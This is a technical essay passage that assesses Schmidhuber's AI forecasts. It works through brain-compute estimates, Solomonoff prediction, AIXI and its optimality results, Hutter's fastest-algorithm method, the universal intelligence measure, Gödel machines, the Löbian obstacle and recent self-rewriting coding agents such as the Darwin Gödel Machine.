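Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. Moravec judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He scaled this up by the size of the brain to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, counted the signals that cross the brain's synapses. There are between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ each second, and if each counts as 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain,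 and that a need for more than 10²¹ was unlikely.

By Carlsmith's middle figure, the forecast for 2015 came true in 2008, when IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations per second. The fastest machine of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, reached about 3 × 10¹⁶. A single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that cost about $26,000 in 2025, also does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

The larger forecast starts from the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that in June 2025 it had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, or about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which was the record at the time. The table shows when the largest site would match 8.3 billion brains at three growth rates: the recent doubling of the record every seven months, the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales, and the 49 per cent a year that better chips alone would give.

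| Operations per second for one brain | Brains matched in June 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | 2.5-fold a year | 49% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 30 million | 2030 | 2031 | 2039 |
| 10¹⁵ | 300,000 | 2034 | 2036 | 2051 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3,000 | 2037 | 2041 | 2062 |
| 10²¹ | 0.3 | 2045 | 2051 | 2085 |

Schmidhuber's dates still look possible. If the lowest estimate for the brain is right, better chips alone would be enough, but if the brain performs 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ operations per second, budgets would have to keep growing. The fastest column is doubtful because of the electricity it would require. The power supply of the largest site has been doubling about every ten months, and if that continued until 2034, it would grow about 1,300-fold. A site that began with 300 megawatts would need nearly 400 gigawatts, not far below the average consumption of the United States.

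The comparison also leaves out memory. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses stores one byte, a brain holds 100 terabytes, as much as the fast memory of about 1,250 H100s. Chips rarely reach their advertised speed on real work because they spend much of the time waiting for data. Most importantly, a count of operations does not include what the brain has learned or the program that makes the operations useful.

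### Do faster machines supply the programs?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello objected mainly that the program was missing. In their reply to Schmidhuber, they considered automatic programming stalled, but they defined it very strictly. Their definition requires a program that can take a description of any computable function and produce another program that verifiably computes it.

Training a neural network gives a partial answer, because it lets a computer search for a program. Schmidhuber saw a network's connection strengths, or weights, as its program, and on that view calculus shows which way to change the program. Suppose a network has one weight, w, that multiplies its input, and an input of 2 should give 6. The error is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 4(2w − 6). Starting at w = 1, the slope is −16. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from w gives 2.6, repeating the step gives 2.92, and w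 eventually settles at 3. The network then multiplies by three, though no programmer specified that rule.

Large language models do this with billions of weights or more. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. More computing power therefore allows a larger program or more examples. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that the prediction error fell smoothly as computation grew, by roughly 11 per cent for every tenfold increase. The returns diminished, but regularly enough for companies to plan around. A single H100 at full speed would need about 30,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra.

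The critics were still right that speed is not enough, since a faster computer running the software of 1990 would not have learned to write programs. People also had to invent the training methods and network designs, collect the data, and make the algorithms more efficient.

Their definition of automatic programming, however, requires something no machine can do. For example, a function could be defined to always return 1 if a certain program eventually stops, and always return 0 if it runs forever. The function is computable either way, because it only ever gives one answer. But choosing the correct version requires knowing whether the program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. A fairer test is whether machines can write and verify the kind of software people use.

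The field had stalled on getting machines to write programs, but language models now do so routinely. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month.

Running a program on test cases can reveal mistakes but cannot rule them out. In formal verification, a person or a machine writes a proof that the software meets an exact specification, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Writing such proofs by hand is extremely slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Verifying that software does everything its users want also requires an exact statement of what they want, which is often the hardest part to write.

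## Problem solvers that are optimal in theory

In 2006 Schmidhuber cited new theorems about the best possible predictors, agents and problem solvers to support his forecast that software would keep pace with hardware. Several came from Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the same Swiss laboratory. How relevant the theorems are to real machines depends on what "optimal" means in each case and how much computation the method needs.

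### An agent in an unknown world

The agent in these theorems tries to maximise u(t), the expected future reward defined earlier, without knowing which probabilities govern its world. The theory assumes only that some computer program could calculate those probabilities. In 2003 Schmidhuber called this a weak assumption, since without it nobody could specify the environment formally. Most earlier work on learning agents had assumed far more, usually that the current input contains everything the agent needs to know. That assumption fails for a robot that has put a tool in a closed drawer, because the robot has to remember where the tool is.

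### Weighing every computable hypothesis

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff showed how to predict under such a weak assumption. His method uses every hypothesis that a program can express. Each hypothesis μ gives a probability for the next observation, and the prediction is the weighted average

ξ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …

A hypothesis whose shortest program has n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. After each observation, the method multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that observation.

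The full list of hypotheses is infinite, but four are enough to show how a prediction works. The program lengths here are invented.

| Hypothesis | Length (bits) | Starting weight | Weight after 1, 1, 1 | Weight after 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 alternate | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| Three 1s, then only 0s | 6 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

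After three 1s, "always 1" has 89 per cent of the remaining weight, and the chance of another 1 is 92 per cent. If the next digit is a 0 instead, "always 1" is ruled out. The odd hypothesis at the bottom, which started with very little weight, now has twice as much as the coin, and the chance of another 0 is 83 per cent.

Solomonoff's predictions converge on the true probabilities as the data grow. This is easy to show for a sequence without randomness. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, so the true hypothesis starts with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the method always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates hypotheses that held at least half the remaining weight. After 1,001 mistakes, the total weight left would be less than the weight of the true hypothesis, which is impossible because the true hypothesis is never eliminated. The method therefore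 makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

Random sequences make some errors unavoidable, even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Hutter proved that the extra loss from using the mixture grows no faster than the square root of the unavoidable loss. If the unavoidable loss rises a hundredfold, the limit on the extra loss rises only about tenfold.

No computer can carry out the method. Some of the candidate programs run forever without producing another symbol, and Turing's 1936 result means that no algorithm can always identify them. A computer can approach the true weights by running more and more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close it is.

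A shorter list of hypotheses makes the mixture practical. Schmidhuber suggests averaging the forecasts of 1,000 commercial stock-market programs, which should make a user rich if just one of them is close to the truth. If one program were never wrong and all started with equal weight, the weighted vote would make at most nine mistakes. Each mistake would remove at least half of the remaining weight, so ten would leave less than the thousandth that belongs to the perfect program. But the guarantee depends on somebody having already written a good program, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

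### The Speed Prior

Schmidhuber made the mixture computable by giving less weight to hypotheses that take a long time to run. Under his Speed Prior, the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most a constant divided by t.

He defines it using a machine that tosses a coin to choose each bit of a random program, and tosses it again whenever the program runs out of time. Heads doubles the time allowed, and tails ends the run. A program that needs 1,000 times as many steps as another of the same length must get about ten more heads in a row, which makes it about 1,000 times less likely. Longer programs are also less likely, both because the coin has to produce each extra bit and because each extra bit halves the time allowed.

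Schmidhuber proved that a computer can calculate the Speed Prior's predictions to any chosen accuracy, and that they are not much worse than those of a predictor that knows the true process. For this he had to assume more about the world than Solomonoff, whose hypotheses can include a fair coin. The Speed Prior treats all data as the output of a deterministic program with limited time. Schmidhuber was willing to believe that the whole universe is the output of such a program, following a suggestion by Konrad Zuse, and argued that quantum physics provides no evidence against it.

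Even so, "computable" here means only that the calculation eventually ends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still describes agents based on a speed prior as impractical.

### AIXI

An agent must plan as well as predict, because its actions affect what happens next. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, adds planning to Solomonoff's mixture. At each step it considers every possible course of action up to some horizon and uses the mixture to calculate the expected reward of each. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, updates the mixture's weights and plans again.

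This also settles how much the agent should explore. Suppose that the left lever of a machine always pays 0.5. The right lever either always pays 1, with probability 10 per cent, or never pays anything. With 100 turns left, pulling only the left lever earns 50. Trying the right one first, and returning to the left if it fails, earns on average

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 99 × 0.5 = 54.55.

With five turns left, the same experiment earns 2.3 on average, compared with 2.5 for staying with the left lever. Trying the right lever is worthwhile only if more than nine turns remain. If the starting probability were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, more than 999 turns would have to remain. The best amount of exploration depends heavily on the starting weights, and this dependence later caused problems for the theory.

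By construction, AIXI earns the highest possible reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more, but it may not do best in any particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car AIXI was driving. Google's self-driving system starts with a great deal of knowledge about roads, while AIXI would have to learn it while driving.

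*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the definition beyond sums of rewards to other ways of valuing a whole history, provided that events make less and less difference the further in the future they are.

AIXI is uncomputable because the mixture is, and planning requires still more computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible inputs at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means comparing 10⁴⁰ possible futures. Hutter also designed a computable version that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and l bits, but it needs time proportional to t × 2ˡ. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹.

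### The fastest provably correct program

For some problems the solution is easy to specify but hard to compute quickly. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a single method that handles all of them almost as fast as the best program anyone could prove correct. Its input is a formal specification, which can be a slow but correct program, and a particular case x to solve. The method divides its time between three tasks:

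- 10 per cent goes on listing every possible proof, in search of those showing that some program p always gives the right answer within a stated time limit.
- 10 per cent goes on calculating these time limits for the case x.
- 80 per cent goes on running the program with the lowest limit so far, in bursts of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and switching whenever a faster one turns up.

Hutter proved that the total time is at most

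5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time limit of program p on case x, and s(x) is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on x. The bound holds for every provably correct p at once, including programs that nobody has discovered. The factor of 5 comes from the bursts, which can waste up to three quarters of the running time, and from the 20 per cent that goes to the other two tasks.

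Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a method from 1969 takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knew whether any method took only a multiple of n² log n. If one exists and somebody could prove it, Hutter's search would already run within a factor of five of its running time on large enough tables.

This is the meaning of "asymptotically optimal". As the cases grow, the fixed cost c becomes small by comparison with the rest. But c is enormous, because the search goes through all possible proofs in order of length. There are up to 2^(L+1) texts of at most L bits, and checking each takes a number of steps proportional to L². Hutter's estimate is

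c = 40 × 2^(L+1) × (a multiple of L²),

where L is the length of the proof that p works. The next table takes the multiple as 1 and assumes 3 × 10²⁰ steps per second, the speed of the largest AI data centre of June 2025.

| Length of the proof | Steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 bits | 2 × 10²⁰ | under a second |
| 60 bits | 3 × 10²³ | 18 minutes |
| 80 bits | 6 × 10²⁹ | 65 years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁶ | 107 million years |
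| 1,000 bits | 9 × 10³⁰⁸ | 9 × 10²⁸⁰ years |

In plain text, 100 bits is about 12 characters, and proving any useful program correct would take far more. Faster hardware barely helps, since each doubling of speed allows a proof only about one bit longer. At a thousandfold gain per decade, the rate Schmidhuber assumed in 2006, the limit would rise by ten bits every ten years. Raising it from 80 bits to 1,000 would take about nine centuries. Exponential progress in hardware therefore produces only linear progress here, so this theorem is poor evidence that the two were advancing together.

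In his 2006 talk, Schmidhuber said that the method was not quite the "holy grail" of computer science because the constant might be huge. He was bolder in his 2012 update, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He wrote that the blueprint of a universal AI already exists, since almost all imaginable problems are big enough to make the constant negligible. He added that the only reason not to give up computer science is that many real problems are too small. Almost all problems are big enough in a mathematical sense, because only finitely many problem sizes lie below any given threshold. But with a proof of 1,000 bits, a problem is "big enough" only if the best program for it also needs something like 10³⁰⁸ steps, which no computer would ever finish.

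One better argument for the method is that the proof search doesn't depend on x, so a machine that solves many cases has to do it only once. Hutter also hoped that better theorem provers would replace the blind listing of proofs, which looks more reasonable now than it did in 2002. Among recent achievements of AI, Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that a system produced in one batch, many of them with computer-checkable proofs. Such systems find long proofs because they have learned which steps are worth trying. But nobody can prove how long they will take, so Hutter's time bound would no longer apply.

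The restriction to provable programs is also essential. Manuel Blum showed in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program, because every program for them can be replaced by a much faster one. Hutter avoids this by ignoring programs without a proof. It follows from Gödel's work that Hutter's method can't prove its own correctness, since such a proof would also show that the proof system is consistent.

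### Several kinds of optimality

Researchers have proposed several definitions of "optimal" for agents such as AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined how each definition fares when the agent might face any computable environment.

| Kind of optimality | What it requires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced Pareto | The highest weighted average reward over all environments | AIXI has it, but only for its own weights |
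| Self-optimizing | In every environment, average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start | No agent can achieve it |
| Pareto | No other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every agent has it |
| Strong asymptotic | The shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero | No deterministic agent can achieve it |
| Weak asymptotic | The average shortfall over time shrinks to zero | AIXI fails, but another agent succeeds |

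In 2006, Schmidhuber relied on the self-optimizing and Pareto results. Hutter had proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that an agent using the mixture is self-optimizing whenever any agent could be. One such case is a world where the current state contains all the relevant information and the agent can always recover from its mistakes. But the class of all computable environments also contains worlds with two doors, one leading to full reward forever and the other to none. For each such world there is another with the doors swapped, and no agent can choose correctly in both.

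Pareto-optimality fails for the opposite reason, because every agent satisfies it. If a rival does better in some environment than an agent that always does nothing, the two must choose different actions after some shared history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever to an agent that does nothing at that point and zero to all others. A short program can compute this environment, so it belongs to the class, and the rival does worse in it. The same argument works for any agent. Leike extended the result to agents that act partly at random in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

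The more damaging result concerns the weights, which depend on program length and therefore on the choice of programming language (in the theory's terms, the universal machine). For prediction, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of the weight to a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows some arbitrary rule. If the agent ever breaks the rule in that world, its reward drops to zero forever. An agent that follows the rule never sees evidence against this world, so the world keeps its weight, and the agent continues to follow the rule unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero.

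For instance, suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the arbitrary rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI would follow the rule and earn a third of the possible reward, whereas tossing a coin would earn half.

Leike and Hutter call such a machine unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine is. One common test is whether a short program can translate between the odd machine and an ordinary one, and the odd machine can pass it. If the agent abandons the rule only when its expected reward falls below one thousandth of the maximum, the translation in one direction takes just ten bits. In the other direction it takes little more than a description of the ordinary machine and the rule, which can be simple. Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to identify natural machines mathematically also failed.

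### What survives, and later work

AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about the actions it avoids, however good they are. An agent that maximizes only the next reward is safe from dogmatic priors, since a threat about the distant future can't affect it.

A more general remedy is to make the agent explore more than its calculations recommend. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this and satisfies the weak asymptotic definition on any universal machine. But it sometimes has to take actions that it calculates will sharply reduce its reward or be very dangerous. The definition also sets too low a standard, because it compares the agent with the best possible from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit can count as optimal if it does as well as any agent could there.

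*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI by a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, instead designed an agent that doesn't model the world. It predicts how much reward each action will bring, usually takes the best one, and occasionally acts at random. They proved that it eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best achievable reward. Agents that never act at random, including AIXI, aren't guaranteed to come within even a quarter of the reward scale of that best reward.

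The proof requires one of the agent's hypotheses to correctly describe its future rewards. This condition is circular because those rewards depend on the agent's later choices, which depend on its predictions of future rewards. Kim and Lee can meet the condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the device. They also tested a computable approximation, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

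The prediction half of the theory has turned out to be closer to practice. The true hypothesis starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its program, so the mixture gives the data at least 2⁻ᴷ times their true probability. The mixture's total log loss, a measure of prediction error, therefore exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most K bits. Training a language model also reduces its total log loss on a large body of text. Genewein and colleagues argue that such training approximates Solomonoff's ideal, and that the approximation improves with scale. They also cite work showing that a good enough predictor can do most of what AIXI does.

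This gives the theory some credit for describing the right target. However, the same report, which Hutter co-wrote, concedes that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

### A formal measure of intelligence

In 2006 Schmidhuber called AIXI a yardstick for any future approach to general AI. Shane Legg and Hutter turned it into a numerical scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After collecting about 70 informal definitions of intelligence, they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

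Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect there. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

The weights produce some strange comparisons. An agent that succeeds only in an environment of 5 bits scores about a million times as much as one that succeeds only in an environment of 25 bits. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

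The choice of universal machine is a problem here too. Legg and Hutter noted in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier version of their proposal, that changing the machine alters K by no more than a fixed amount, so they simply picked one. But even a change within that limit can multiply an environment's weight by a very large factor. A different machine could give both environments in the example a length of 15 bits, and the two agents would tie. Leike and Hutter proved that, for a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. For another machine, the first action alone determines whether an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001.

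Charting the progress of AI from year to year requires a measure that people can calculate, and K is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that the original definition is unsuitable for testing real agents. They still thought a continuous score was more informative about small advances than a pass-or-fail Turing test, and noted that the measure ranks simple learning agents in a sensible order. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests using the Speed Prior to make the score computable. Either approach could in principle give results for particular dates, but those results would depend on the machine, the time limit and the choice of test environments.

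Even a perfect version of the score would measure something different from what most people mean by progress in AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a way of learning, so the fair comparison is with the method for training a language model, not with the finished model. A model already trained on much of the internet starts with an advantage that the score doesn't account for. Genewein and colleagues use the score only informally, to support the idea that intelligence can extend far beyond the human level.

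The scale also has an upper limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Leike and Hutter's version, every agent's score does too. An Omega point could therefore never appear on it as a curve going to infinity, and any steady rise would eventually have to slow down. The formula doesn't relate the score to practical effects, so a tiny gain near the top might still transform the world. The theorems establish that there is a best possible agent by this measure, but they don't show how far today's systems are from it or how fast they are approaching it.

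### Sloman's toy crane

In his reply to Schmidhuber in Eden and colleagues' volume, Sloman objected that the formal problem has little to do with building a Meccano crane. He described Schmidhuber's setting as "data mining in a discrete stream of vectors", and admitted that he had not tried to follow all the mathematics. A real robot has eyes, ears, touch and a sense of balance, each working at its own pace, and the crane grows more complicated as the robot builds it. Sloman couldn't see how a sequence of fixed-length lists of numbers related to this.

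He also proposed a practical test, in which people inside and outside machine learning would agree on a set of challenges and later assess progress together. He had already shown the crane problem and a simpler one to several machine-learning researchers, but none had come back with a demonstration.

Legg and Hutter had already addressed the complaint about format in 2007, when they wrote that their definition leaves open which sensors and limbs an agent has, because all information passes through very general channels. A digital photograph has the same number of pixels whether it shows one girder or fifty, so a fixed-length list of inputs doesn't limit the complexity of the scene. Sensors that work at different speeds can share one fast clock, with a blank entry when a sensor has nothing new. Genewein and colleagues add that the class of computable environments includes worlds that keep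 changing and worlds with other intelligent beings. The theorems cover a workshop with a box of Meccano in it if a computer can simulate that workshop.

Current AI provides some support for this answer, since many language models receive pictures as sequences of fixed-length vectors and can describe how the objects in them relate to one another. This support is limited because describing a crane, for example, is much easier than building one.

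But Sloman was asking how a machine could come to understand girders, bolts and the ways they fit together, and the reply shows only that a stream of numbers can represent them. The mathematical guarantees offer little help with learning. If the shortest program for the workshop had a million bits, Solomonoff's bound would allow up to a million mistaken predictions, whereas a child can build a toy crane after far fewer. Earlier experience would reduce that number for either, because what the agent already knows shortens the description of what is new. Schmidhuber's formalism allows for such experience, since the agent has one long life and never starts again from nothing. The theorems don't specify how much experience a robot would need before it could build the crane, so that has to be found by experiment.

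## Programs that rewrite themselves

Hutter's search never gets better at searching, so it must repeat an enormous fixed amount of computation for every new kind of problem. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) tried to remove this limit with the Gödel machine, which can rewrite even its own searcher. Nobody has built a practical one, but since 2025 several research groups have built programs that edit their own code, some of them named after Gödel.

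### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The initial solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a program to replace the current software and a proof that the replacement is worth making.

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes into it:

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
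- Goal axioms state what counts as reward and what each computation costs, including the proof search itself.
- Environment axioms state whatever the designer is willing to assume about the outside world. They can be as weak as the assumption that some program could calculate its probabilities.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at the start, so the machine has a complete description of its own program.
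- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.

A program can contain its own full description, although this sounds circular. It can use the same technique that programmers have long used to write programs that print their own source code.

The searcher can change a proof in only a few ways. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, delete a line, or record something it has just read from memory as a fact. None of these can introduce an invalid step, so checking a proof is trivial. A replacement passes the test when the last line of a proof is

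u(switch at time t₁) > u(keep the current program at time t₁),

where u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because the inequality must still apply when the machine has finished checking it. The machine then runs the new program, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher and even the axioms. It may also change the goal, but only if the old goal favours the change.

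### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem applies when a formula can express the goal, the axioms are consistent, and the machine found the rewrite by proving the inequality above. The rewrite is then "globally optimal", in the sense that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one later.

The proof is short. Keeping the current program means continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, the right-hand side would be the larger one, and the machine could not have proved that the left-hand side was larger. The left-hand side likewise includes the value of any rewrites the new program later makes to itself.

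For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left to live and earns one point each time it presses a button. A press takes two steps. The machine spends half its time on proof search, so it presses once every four steps and would earn 250 points. A candidate rewrite deletes the proof searcher and does nothing but press. Any rewrite takes 20 steps to install, so this one earns 980/2 = 490 points. If the machine waits k steps before making this rewrite or any other, it earns at most

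k/4 + (980 − k)/2 = 490 − k/4,

because the axioms state that no program can press faster than once every two steps. Waiting is therefore always worse, and the machine has its proof. It gives up looking for improvements forever, which in this world is the right decision. Schmidhuber accepts that in some dull environments a Gödel machine does best by becoming dumb.

In a different world, a second button gives three points per press if the machine's axioms are consistent and nothing if they are not. If they are consistent, a program that presses only this button would score 1,470 points. But Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot prove that switching to this program is better, and it never switches. Pressing the button once would settle the question, but adding that experiment to the program is also a rewrite that needs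 a proof.

The theorem compares a rewrite only with others that the searcher would find, so this does not count as a failure. "Optimal" means optimal relative to what the axioms can prove. The theorem gives no guarantee about a machine that finds no rewrite and runs its poor initial solver until the end. Consistent axioms can also be false, and a machine with a wrong description of its hardware could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

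Schmidhuber was not worried about unprovable improvements, arguing that people can hardly do better than the machine where no proof exists. This argument seems hasty, since engineers adopt useful changes all the time without proving anything about them, as they did with deep learning.

### The cost of finding a proof

The Gödel machine's proof search improves on Hutter's method, which lists every proof in order of length. It tries short programs that write proofs, because a short program can produce a long proof if the proof has a regular structure. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of n instructions gets about 1/Kⁿ of the running time.

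Suppose K is 64 and the right program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof. If the program has ten instructions, the search takes about 10²¹ steps, or four seconds at the speed of the largest AI data centre of June 2025. A 20-instruction program would take about 140 billion years to find at the same speed.

A Gödel machine's main theoretical advantage over Hutter's method is that it can reduce such overhead by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first proof with its original searcher. Schmidhuber thought some early proofs would be easy to find. For example, a machine that begins with a computable version of AIXI has to get through a huge set-up phase before it acts. If its axioms include the fact that pressing a lever brings the maximum reward, a short proof shows that it should skip the set-up and start pressing. But the designer must already know about the lever to write those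 axioms.

Bas Steunebrink and his colleague Schmidhuber worked on an implementation in 2011 and 2012. They concentrated on the layer beneath the proofs, designing a small language and a virtual machine that let a running program inspect and change its own code and computational state. This made the self-reference concrete, but it didn't reduce the computation needed for the proof search. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), researchers could not build a feasible implementation until they had agents based on large language models, and those agents do not search for proofs.

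### Trusting a successor

A more basic difficulty arises when the new program will also rewrite itself based on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Suppose a machine is deciding whether to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and acts only after proving that an action is good. The machine can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, since that would make the successor pointless. It therefore needs a general principle that whatever can be proved good from the axioms really is good.

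The machine can't prove this principle. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A system that proved this for every statement, including 0 = 1, would also prove that 0 = 1, and would be useless. A consistent machine can therefore trust its successor's reasoning about an action only if it has already proved that the action is good.

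One workaround is to give the successor weaker axioms. A machine that uses a system A, plus an axiom stating that A is trustworthy, can approve a successor that uses A alone. But that successor can approve only something weaker still, so the axioms weaken with each generation, which is a problem for a machine that is supposed to improve itself indefinitely.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that giving a machine too much trust in its successors is also dangerous. In their example, an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Today's agent proves that tomorrow's agent will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job until tomorrow. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares found partial solutions to both problems but no complete one.

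The obstacle seems to affect even one of Schmidhuber's favourite examples. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worthwhile. A faster searcher finds later rewrites sooner, but this helps only if those rewrites are good, which the machine cannot prove in general. It might still prove that the speed-up helps in another way, such as by leaving more time for the solver. Probabilistic reasoning may also reduce the problem, since a machine that needs only good odds can accept rewrites without being certain that they are good.

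### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber's own group had used a less demanding standard in the 1990s. Their success-story algorithm let a program change the way it learned, and periodically undid any changes that had not led to faster reward. Because such tests measure only past performance, Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but researchers have gone back to testing in practice.

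*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a programming agent a tool for running tests, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up.

Their system rewrites a coding agent, which consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, tools and routine for working through a task. The system edits the scaffold's Python code but does not change the model. It started with a very simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and the editor could only replace whole files.

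In each round, the system picks a parent agent from an archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, and the copy attempts a set of programming tasks. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few working children. An agent that solves a fraction a of the tasks and has n such children gets the weight

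1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to be the next parent. This keeps the search from settling too early on one line of descent, and the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

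After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had gained an editor that could change individual lines and a routine for making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

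To find out what caused the gain, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. When the original agent made all the edits, so that nothing learned about editing carried over, the SWE-bench score still reached 39 per cent. About two thirds of the gain therefore required no self-improvement in the strict sense. This comparison slightly favours the full system, which cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor. Always choosing the best agent as the parent gave 39.7 per cent, and keeping only the latest agent gave 23 per cent.

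### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025), shows that this is often wrong. An agent with a mediocre score can have more successful descendants than one with a high score.

They therefore judge an agent by its whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its children pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 9 of 20 and its children pass 25 of 40. A itself scores higher than B, but its clade has passed only 37 per cent of its tests, compared with 57 per cent for B's, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a new agent that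 keeps failing.

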